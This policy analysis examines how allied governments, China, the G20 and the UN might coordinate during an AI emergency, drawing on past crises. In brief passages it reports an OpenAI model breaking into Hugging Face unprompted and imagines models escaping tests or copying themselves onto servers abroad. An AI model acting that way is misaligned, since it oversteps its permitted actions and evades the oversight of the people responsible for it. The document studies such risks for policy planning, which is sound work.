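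### Where France and Germany differ from the Commission

France and Germany keep control of their own national security, so their intelligence agencies would judge who might use a new model in an attack. The Commission could ask for the model to be withdrawn without seeing what those agencies knew.

France has a national AI champion, Mistral, to protect. In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and preferred codes of conduct. Macron now sponsors an international call for safety standards, but he still wants less dependence on the United States. Chan reported that the French government has started making civil servants replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video system. In a crisis, France would probably support strict tests for American models and resist rules that mainly burdened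 smaller European developers.

Merz signed the September call, which asks for mandatory testing, and this suggests that Germany has moved further from its 2023 position. Germany's hopes of independence also depend partly on Canada, because the Canadian company Cohere bought the German developer Aleph Alpha this year. The Commission, too, wants European AI, and it published a plan for "tech sovereignty" in June. Its main difference from the two governments is that it has a law to enforce, and it must apply that law to Mistral as well as to OpenAI.

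### Canada wants partners, and Japan has a process to protect

Canada reacted to the June suspension more openly than most. On his way to the G7 summit, Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest companies. The plan would presumably benefit Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the company's focus at the summit was extending its "sovereign" AI partnerships from Canada and Germany to the whole G7, according to Chan. Under such partnerships, customers would own their models and data and run them on computers in their own country.

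Carney signed both autumn appeals, so he wants outside checks on American models as well as a substitute for them. His government has few legal means to insist on either. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The Emergencies Act of 1988 allows temporary orders, including directions to provide essential services, in a national emergency that no other law can deal with. It could help restore hospitals after an attack, but it is poorly suited to dealing with a foreign company that has only announced a model. Canada's access to American intelligence through the Five Eyes is a better asset than these legal powers. Carney would speak for Canada, and Evan Solomon, the AI minister, would do much of the detailed work.

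Japan's leading banks were due to get Mythos in May, weeks before Washington showed that it could take such a model away, so Japan has an immediate interest in keeping access for defenders. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, has treated Mythos as a matter for banks and the G7's finance track, and she would be an obvious person to speak for Japan on the financial side of a crisis. The communications ministry handles much of the G7's digital work, and the prime minister heads the country's AI strategy headquarters.

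Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology. Officials can investigate misuse, issue guidance and ask companies to cooperate, but the law sets no fines for those that refuse. A separate cyber defence law from the same year provides for police and the armed forces to disable servers that attackers are using. That law would help against a hacking group with a stolen model, but it would help much less against a lawful product on a company's own servers.

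Japan also has a diplomatic stake in the voluntary approach because it launched the Hiroshima Process, in which many Japanese companies take part. A new body with compulsory powers might make that process look obsolete, so Japan has a reason to build on existing G7 groups instead. This is an inference from Japan's interests, and Japan may be absent from the two autumn lists for a simpler reason, such as a slow internal review.

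### Safer models or reliable access?

All these governments want American models to be safer, and they also want reliable access to them. Pressing for safety can endanger access, because no law obliges a company to sell in Europe or Canada. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer that faced an EU recall could withhold its next model from Europe, and European banks would then have to defend themselves with older tools.

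Washington could also retaliate. In September the White House reportedly asked companies to delay AISI's access to new models. The Trump administration could easily interpret Burnham's demand for independent checks as a demand for a British veto.

A safety measure can backfire even if it is carried out as intended. If the Commission had a model withdrawn across the EU, companies there could no longer use it to find flaws in their own software, but attackers elsewhere could still use it against European targets. If a model is very good at hacking, restricting it to vetted defenders would usually make more sense than withdrawing it completely.

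The case for staying quiet is weaker than it looks, however. Canada and Japan had no law that threatened Anthropic in June, but still lost Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else. Four days later the British government boasted to the House of Lords of AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), but AISI had been cut off too. The EU is also a very large market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code of practice that accompanies its rules. Companies seem willing to accept a fair amount of supervision to sell there.

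How much the allies risk probably depends on what they ask for. Prompt incident reports would take a developer little effort and leave Washington in charge. Mandatory testing before release could delay a product by weeks, and letting a foreign government block the release would be even worse from the American point of view. Allies that care most about access would do well to ask for incident reports first.

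They could also try to depend less on American models. The Lords heard that Britain is putting £1.6 billion into its own AI capabilities, with £500 million going directly into British companies and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan. Canada and the EU have plans of their own. These plans might produce useful models, but they are unlikely to produce a replacement for Mythos or its successors in the next year or two. If one of these countries did build a frontier model, its government would face the same question from its allies about who may test and use it.

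Chinese open-weight models are a quicker substitute. Once a Canadian utility has downloaded one, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. But Kimi K3's weak safeguards suggest that allies would be trading safety for reliable access.

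## Could China and the United Nations be part of a response?

No G7 government can order Moonshot or DeepSeek to hold back a model. The Chinese government probably can, but it doesn't belong to any of the groups that American allies would call first. The organisers of a crisis summit therefore have to choose between a small group that can meet quickly and a larger one that includes China, the other main country developing frontier models.

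### Seven governments or many?

The best argument for a small group is that its members can share more with each other. After an announcement like the one about Mythos, the most useful information is which software flaws remain unrepaired and how the model finds them. American officials might share some of that with close allies, but they would hardly share it with China, whose hackers they suspect of looking for the same flaws, so everyone would say less if Xi Jinping were on the call. A small group is also enough when one American company holds every copy of the model, because the US government and the company can contain it without China's help.

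The argument for a wide group is that restricting an American model helps only until someone else has an equally good one. AISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking. If a Chinese developer then published the weights of a comparable model, the G7's restrictions would have helped for less than a year, and only the Chinese government could have asked that developer to wait.

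China could also mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack. In July an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling it to. If it had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack from American servers and had little reason to believe it was an accident. A call among G7 leaders would not help with that, because China is not in the G7.

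The case for including China depends largely on whether it could undo the response or misread the event. A small group seems better for an unreleased model that its developer still controls. For an open-weight model, or one acting on its own across borders, leaving China out would be a serious mistake. Leaders could do both by having the G7 meet while the American president phones Xi, but that only works if someone in Beijing is ready to take the call and knows what it is about.

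### What China wants

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council in September against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. He presumably had in mind a US-led coalition of the kind that Dario Amodei reportedly proposed at Evian.

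This position suits Chinese companies, which gain customers abroad by publishing their models' weights. China also wants advanced American chips, and the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on them three days before Xi met President Trump in November. Chinese negotiators might well ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety, and an American president would find that request very hard to grant in the middle of a crisis.

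Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. Sceptics can point out that he gives up little by saying this, since any slowdown at the frontier would help Chinese developers catch up. But Chinese officials have also included AI in their own emergency plans. Those plans are mostly for domestic use and don't slow down OpenAI, so a wish to catch up doesn't easily explain them.

### Planning for AI as for earthquakes

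*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest English account of these plans. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as things that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In April, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response on AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. That seems right, though listing AI incidents in a plan does not mean the government has prepared for them.

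China's Emergency Response Law divides any emergency into four phases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied them to generative AI in a set of guidelines that also define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. For a model that is dangerously good at hacking, the phases would work roughly like this:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** The developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model has them.
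2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It tests the model regularly and watches for suspicious requests from users.
3. **Response and rescue.** Once an attack begins, it restricts access to the model, fixes what it can and reports to the authorities.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators work out what went wrong, and the developer and officials change their plans.

China also has a compulsory check before release, which neither Britain nor the US federal government has. Since 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment. The accompanying standard covers 31 risks, including banned content, discrimination and unfair commercial practices. It mostly leaves out catastrophic risks, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can take over a corporate network.

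China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 gives some idea of how its authorities behave under pressure. The agent spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cyber emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators quickly moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, rather than restrict the software itself.

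### Frontier safety policies for China

Zhang and colleagues want China to make frontier safety policies compulsory. In these policies, a developer names dangerous levels of ability, promises to test for them, and says what safeguards it will apply at each. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one.

The paper mainly recommends using the existing registration system. Before offering a frontier model to the public, a company would have to file a safety policy that defines several danger levels beyond the model's current capabilities, and have the model tested for catastrophic risks. Regulators could use tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, has already developed. They could let companies set their own danger levels or require particular safeguards at each one. The paper also suggests writing the duty into a future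 AI law and setting up dedicated channels for developers to report incidents to the authorities.

The case for compulsion is fairly strong, because voluntary promises have a poor record. Three Chinese companies committed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had by the end of 2025. A survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Western companies' promises can be unreliable too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

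The paper concedes that such policies work only for dangers that somebody can foresee and measure, and that they depend on good tests and honest companies. A bigger problem for China may be its enthusiasm for open weights. The main tool in the third phase is restricting access, which a developer can no longer do once it publishes the weights, so nearly all the useful decisions about an open-weight model come before release.

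### The export controls proposed in October

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not using it through a website, app or API. Howard Lutnick took nearly the opposite approach in June, treating foreigners' use of Fable 5 over the internet as an export.

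The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese officials could perhaps use even a simplified licence to delay the publication of a dangerous model's weights. This would fit one of the commerce ministry's stated aims, preventing misuse. But the draft does not create an emergency power, and a government that wants the world to adopt Chinese models has good reason to use such delays sparingly.

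### Is there a crisis line between Washington and Beijing?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round on safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former American officials' view that such talks would show the United States how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. China would presumably learn the same about the United States, which may be why both sides agreed. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University's DigiChina, was more cautious and called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

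US and Chinese trade negotiators began detailed discussions in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the weekend's talks had covered a way for each government to warn the other about dangerous incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

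China and the United States agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one says "SI" instead of "AI". They also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China soon called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

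Bessent said on 10 November that the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

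Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) counts this as their third meeting of the year. Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

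Neither the United States nor China has explained how their understanding on military AI will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It would not obviously apply to a company's model that escaped from a test, because no military decision would be involved.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, there was no public report that the round had taken place or that the channel was operating. Crisis planners should assume that the United States and China have no working line for AI incidents.

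Even a working line would need people at both ends who understand the message. Bessent has led the American side, but the SI Force has assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to collect companies' warnings. An OpenAI report of an escaped model might therefore have to pass from the Pentagon to the Treasury before anyone told China. Officials would also have to admit that an American model had attacked a Chinese target, probably before they knew how much damage it had done.

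The other side also has to be willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for a "habit of talking" before an emergency. Regular talks would at least let officials learn each other's names and agree on what counts as serious.

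Experts have been meeting without their governments for longer. In September 2024 a group from several countries, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, called for institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, so what he hears can reach officials. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October 2026 event at the Brookings Institution in Washington, where specialists discussed practical steps for the new official dialogue. People who know each other from such meetings could help explain a confusing technical report, but they can't promise anything on a government's behalf or pass on classified results.

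### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

A response through the United Nations could include the most countries. France convened the Security Council's September meeting on AI, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Three company heads spoke: Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's model had attacked two months earlier.

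Amodei and Altman asked governments to set safeguards and to keep control of AI from concentrating in one company or country. According to Borenstein and Peltz, Amodei was more specific. He wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control.

Britain was the most supportive. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were telling governments "in stark terms that it cannot be left to them" to prevent a disaster, and called for a single set of global standards. Although the heads of two American companies had asked for international rules, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, immediately rejected any new global governance structure and offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead.

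A refusal in September means that nobody has prepared a text or procedure the council could use quickly, but it doesn't settle what the United States would do during an attack.

### What could the council order?

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council first has to decide that a situation threatens international peace. The Charter doesn't define such a threat, so the council could apply the term to a model that was attacking power grids in several countries. The council can then call for temporary measures under Article 40 while it considers the matter. Under Article 41, it can require every member state to take steps short of force, such as cutting economic relations and communications.

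In principle, the Security Council could order all states to report incidents or to make companies in their territory stop hosting a particular model. It did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. National governments would have to carry out the order, because the UN has no staff who could inspect a data centre in Virginia or Hangzhou.

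A binding Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States would almost certainly veto an order against an American company it wanted to protect, and China would probably do the same for Moonshot. But if criminals had stolen a model, or a model was copying itself onto servers around the world, neither government would have a company to protect. Both might then let an order pass, if only by abstaining, which does not count as a veto. This is probably the only kind of AI emergency in which the council could use its strongest powers.

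The veto in the Security Council doesn't apply to procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, so nine members could vote to hold a public meeting about a model even if the United States or China objected. Council members keep representatives in New York at all times, so the council could meet within hours. A public meeting would give countries with no testing institute and no seat at the G7 a chance to hear some evidence. If a veto blocked a resolution, the General Assembly would normally debate the matter within ten working days, but its resolutions on such questions are only recommendations.

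### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of research on AI's risks and benefits. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all member states can discuss policy with companies and researchers. The assembly planned the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

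Neither body could manage an emergency, because the panel doesn't test models or give orders, and the dialogue's meetings are about a year apart. The panel can still comment publicly between reports. On 21 September it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

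In a crisis, the UN scientific panel on AI might be most useful for publishing a short explanation of what the evidence does and doesn't support. Chinese officials would have less reason to distrust it than an assessment by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. It would also inform officials such as a minister in Nairobi, who might otherwise hear only from the companies. The panel would need a fast procedure for writing it, and developers or testing institutes would have to share their results. Critics could fairly object that 40 people from many countries are unlikely to agree on anything precise within three days.

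Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is "not in the driver's seat" on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". It may have even less influence than that in the first week of an emergency. The UN matters more afterwards, when it would be hard to get other countries to accept a rule that seven rich countries wrote by themselves.

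### The G20 under two chairs

The G20 is much smaller than the UN. It works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a statement, but no formal veto or Charter procedure hinders discussion.

The United States has chaired the G20 in 2026 and used it mainly to discuss AI and the economy. The US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, is a one-page voluntary pledge with a blank space for the signatory's name. Signatories promise to invest in training and widen access to good jobs. Some of the promises, such as expanding hiring, seem to suit employers at least as well as governments. The compact came out weeks after the summer's incidents with escaped models, but it doesn't mention dangerous abilities, testing or incident reporting.

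The summit in Miami in mid-December may matter mostly because Trump and Xi expect to meet there, for the fourth time this year. They could name the officials who will run the incident channel without the other members' agreement.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to end the year with its Manchester Compact. The chair can put AI at the top of the agenda and propose an emergency call, but can't make anyone join. If a dangerous model appeared that year, a British invitation could bring Trump and Xi onto the same call without either having to ask the other. Russia would be invited too, so leaders would have to discuss unrepaired flaws elsewhere.

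## What do past crises show about how leaders reach agreement?

G7 leaders, G20 leaders and UN agencies have reached agreements within weeks or months of a disaster. Leaders meeting about a new AI model might have to agree before any disaster had happened.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. In their view, the United States and China both put national advantage first, international institutions can't enforce anything, and even allies disagree about basic facts. They think better summits and clearer principles won't change that, but a bad enough shock might, because refusing to cooperate would suddenly be worse for governments than cooperating. They don't want a crisis, but they argue that governments will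 respond to one using whatever already exists, so the quality of the rules will depend on work done beforehand.

Chatham House therefore wants governments to draft agreements now, give AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies, open back channels and hold exercises. It also recommends ways to shut a model down quickly, and emergency powers that start at a fixed trigger and stay subject to the courts.

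The paper came out in March, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. It relies on a few historical cases, whose dates give a rough idea of how fast leaders can move.

### From shock to agreement

| Crisis and starting date | Agreement | Days | Meeting already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | G7 leaders' statement | 9 | yes |
| | Convention on notifying accidents | 153 | no |
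| Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | G7 finance ministers' plan | 25 | yes |
| | G20 leaders' declaration | 61 | no |
| WannaCry attack, 12 May 2017 | G7 finance ministers' communiqué | 1 | yes |
| COVID-19, first report to the WHO, 31 December 2019 | G7 leaders' statement | 76 | no |
| | G20 leaders' statement | 86 | no |

The three fastest agreements all came from meetings that were already scheduled. The G7 also discussed AI at a scheduled meeting, in Evian, five days after Howard Lutnick's order against Anthropic. When somebody had to call a special meeting, agreement took at least two months.

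The figures depend on the starting date. G20 leaders took fifteen months to meet if the count starts in August 2007, when credit markets first seized up. For COVID-19, both figures are a month shorter if the count starts on 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency.

### Chernobyl and the treaty that was half written

The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the explosion at Chernobyl. G7 leaders were due in Tokyo the following week for their annual summit, where they issued the *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986). They criticised Moscow for withholding information and urged governments to write a convention on reporting nuclear accidents "with the least possible delay".

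They also named the text to start from. In 1984 experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, had met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to draw up voluntary advice. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) recommended that neighbouring countries notify each other "forthwith" of a radioactive release that might cross a border, name contacts who could answer at any hour, and test the lines often.

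The IAEA's board decided on 21 May to call governments together. Experts from 62 countries began work in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on two draft treaties by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One treaty turned notifying "forthwith" and keeping round-the-clock contacts into duties. The other covered emergency aid. Governments adopted both on 26 September. The notification treaty took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

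The convention doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Governments must report only releases that could matter to another country, and the country that has the accident is the first to judge whether a release meets that test. The Netherlands wanted governments to report every accident that needed an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference put that off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

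Because of this weakness, the convention might have failed even if it had been in force at the time of Chernobyl. The head of the Soviet delegation said his government had been slow because it did not grasp the scale of the accident or realise that the fallout would cross its borders. An AI developer that misunderstood what its model was doing could honestly give the same excuse for a delay.

The chair's interests also shaped the Tokyo statement. Japan depended on nuclear power, and its diplomats had references to "radiation" and "concerns" removed from the draft, according to declassified records reported by The Japan Times (2017). The leaders instead predicted that the world would use more and more nuclear energy. The United States, which has a much larger AI industry to protect, will chair the G7 from January.

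### Sixty-one days in 2008

By early October 2008, three weeks after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, panic had spread to banks on both sides of the Atlantic. Six central banks cut interest rates together on 8 October, but The Japan Times' *Urgent and exceptional action* (2008) noted that the cuts had not calmed investors. On 10 October, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Washington, where they were gathering for the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

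In a one-page, five-point plan, the ministers of the G7 (2008) promised to "use all available tools" to stop important banks from failing, to get credit moving again, to let banks raise public money, to protect depositors and to restart the market in mortgage securities. The plan gave no sums and named no banks, but each minister could start carrying it out at home without waiting for a treaty. The IMF's policy committee endorsed it within a day, and the fund's managing director called it the "first big success in coordination", according to the IMF's *World Finance Chiefs Back Action Plan to Combat Crisis* (2008).

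The leaders took longer. At Camp David on 18 October, President George W. Bush announced a summit alongside the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, who had been pressing for one, and the head of the European Commission. They wanted to hold it soon after the American presidential election (The Washington Times, 2008). Formal invitations followed on 22 October. The White House did not have to argue long about whom to invite, because G20 finance ministers had been meeting since 1999 (Perino, 2008, *Statement by Press Secretary Dana Perino*).

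On 15 November 2008, the G20 leaders admitted that officials in some advanced countries had failed to keep up with financial innovation. In the White House's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), they agreed on principles for reform and gave their finance ministers until 31 March to take the most urgent steps. They promised not to impose new export restrictions for twelve months. They also wanted the national supervisors of each big international bank to meet regularly as a group.

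The leaders did not agree on binding rules. They called regulation "first and foremost the responsibility of national regulators". Two months into the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, they were still asking those regulators to "develop comprehensive contact lists". The new international standards for bank capital, Basel III, took another two years.

Chatham House attributes the success of the 2008 financial crisis response to four conditions, though it acknowledges that this success is open to dispute. The crisis hurt all the major economies, suitable institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and a few officials had enough authority to act fast. Understanding the cause seems the hardest of these to achieve with AI. In June, for example, officials and security experts could not agree on whether one jailbreak was dangerous.

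### WannaCry and the meeting in Bari

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. On Friday 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other health services and forced them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

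Governments dealt with the 2017 global cyber attack at home first. Britain's home secretary, Amber Rudd, chaired a meeting of the COBR emergency committee, the BBC's *Rudd* reported. President Trump ordered an emergency meeting that Friday night, according to Reuters' *Trump ordered emergency meeting after global cyber attack* (2017).

When WannaCry struck, G7 finance ministers were meeting in Bari, Italy, and had already planned to discuss cybersecurity, according to Rappler. In the G7's *Communiqué* (2017), issued the next day, they asked the cyber expert group, which had existed since 2015, for "high level and non-binding" advice by October on how to assess cybersecurity. This was the fastest agreement in the table, but it was hardly a response to the attack. The communiqué doesn't mention WannaCry, and officials had probably drafted most of it beforehand.

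By then the worst was already over. On Friday evening, a security researcher had activated a "kill switch" in the ransomware by registering a web address.

Chatham House counts Britain's response to the 2017 WannaCry attack as a success, because the new National Cyber Security Centre had the technical credibility to coordinate it. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan but had never tested it locally, so it was unclear who should lead, and some organisations reported the attack to the local police. With email down, staff shared information on WhatsApp. "Success" seems too strong, since one researcher stopped the attack by registering a web address. Chatham House is more convincing when it says that Britain reformed its cyber response afterwards, while very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.

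### COVID-19 had an institution and still went badly

On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, already required governments to report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO declared an international health emergency on 30 January 2020 but could not make governments respond.

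President Macron pressed for a call of G7 leaders, and President Trump, who chaired the group that year, held it by video on 16 March. Ten days later Saudi Arabia, which chaired the G20, held a video call of that group's leaders. They announced $5 trillion in economic support, though this was largely a total of national programmes. Between the two calls, G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus".

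The leaders did not agree on who would get scarce masks and, later, vaccines. Instead, many governments restricted exports of medical supplies. Governments did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until May 2025, and according to Chatham House, its most important parts are still missing or non-binding.

This case complicates the advice to build institutions in advance, because the world already had a health agency, a legal duty to report and years of pandemic planning. Chatham House responds that the WHO was already weak and that governments were fighting over the facts and the blame. That is probably right, but it means an AI body set up before a crisis would do little good unless its members had also agreed to accept its findings.

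### What warnings achieved

All four of these crises involved harm that nobody could deny. A major model announcement may involve no such harm, so the warnings that came before each disaster are a better comparison. Those warnings mostly failed to bring leaders to agreement.

Experts told the IAEA in 1982 that countries needed arrangements for nuclear accidents near borders. This led to voluntary guidelines in January 1985, which the Soviet Union helped write. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded fifteen months later, the Soviet Union said nothing about it for almost three days. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, later said that there is "a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

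The Sun Journal (2008) reported that in April 2008 the G7's finance officials adopted a plan to make markets more transparent and regulators quicker to respond, and urged "rapid implementation". Lehman Brothers failed five months later, and in October the same group promised to "accelerate" reforms it had already endorsed.

Before WannaCry, the health service's IT body sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling hospitals to install the fix, but it had no power to make them do so. It had inspected 88 trusts, and none had passed.

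The WHO's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency in January 2020 was also a warning for most of the world, since countries outside China had reported fewer than a hundred cases and no deaths. Many Western governments did little until March.

People heard these warnings, and most of them led to a document of some kind. But nobody had to act on it.

Other warnings did lead to action:

- The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. They agreed on an emergency hotline the following June, although neither had used a nuclear weapon.
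- In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs, a group of cooling chemicals that warm the climate. Chatham House notes that a complete American-led draft had been ready for years.
- Before 2000, engineers feared that computers would misread the new year's date. The UN brought together officials from more than a hundred countries to compare preparations, over a year before the deadline.
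- In April 2026 bank supervisors in several countries called in their banks within days of the Mythos announcement.

The hotline required very little of either side. The work on the date problem had a fixed deadline, and each country mostly repaired its own computers. The bank supervisors used powers they already had. Kigali is the most impressive of the four because governments accepted binding limits, but they were amending an existing treaty and took years to do it.

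A warning can be enough to bring about measures that require little sacrifice or that officials can take on their own authority, but rivals have rarely responded to one by quickly accepting binding limits. The EU's AI Act shows that a group of countries can pass binding rules on AI without a disaster, though the EU already had a common parliament and court. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing promised in September, two months after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, looks more like the hotline.

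### Two ways in which AI is harder than banking

The people who signed the G7 plan in October 2008 had the power to carry it out. Central banks set interest rates and lend to banks, and finance ministries can put money into banks. When they lacked a power they needed, lawmakers could grant it. Congress, for example, created a $700 billion rescue fund 18 days after Lehman failed. If leaders held a call about an American AI model, only the president would have much power over the company, so in practice the US government would have to carry out any promise to restrict the model.

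Governments can also undo much of a banking crisis by recapitalising a bank or guaranteeing its deposits, and the bank stays where it is. But no agreement can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

WannaCry is the closest of the four cases to this. Microsoft said the attackers used a method stolen from the US National Security Agency. Hackers published it on 14 April 2017, four weeks before the attack, and from then on anyone could use it. Organisations could protect themselves by installing Microsoft's fix, available since March. The National Audit Office said properly managed firewalls would also have kept the ransomware out. Leaders who met after the leak could have done nothing about the method itself, but they would have had four weeks to get computers protected.

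AISI estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, which gives some idea of how long governments would have to act after an announcement. A response as fast as the G7's in 2008, which took 25 days, would fit easily within that time. The Chernobyl convention, a famously quick treaty, took five months. A treaty agreed at that speed might arrive at about the same time as a downloadable model with the same abilities as the one announced.

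### Bad rules can pass quickly too

Waiting for a crisis to break the deadlock is risky. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that although crises have produced governance of some kind, they "have not reliably produced good governance".

The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the clearest warning. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks. The National Security Agency later used one section of it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised this. Lutnick's use of export law in June was far smaller, but it also relied on a very broad reading of a statute.

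Crises also concentrate power. Chatham House considers this one reason the 2008 response worked, because officials could bypass the usual vetoes. It also reports the complaint that the response entrenched unelected financial regulators. Poorer countries suffered from the crash but had little say in the rules that followed. The G20 included more countries than the G7 but still left out more than 170 governments. A G7 call about an AI model would leave out even India and Brazil, whose banks run much of the same software as banks in G7 countries.

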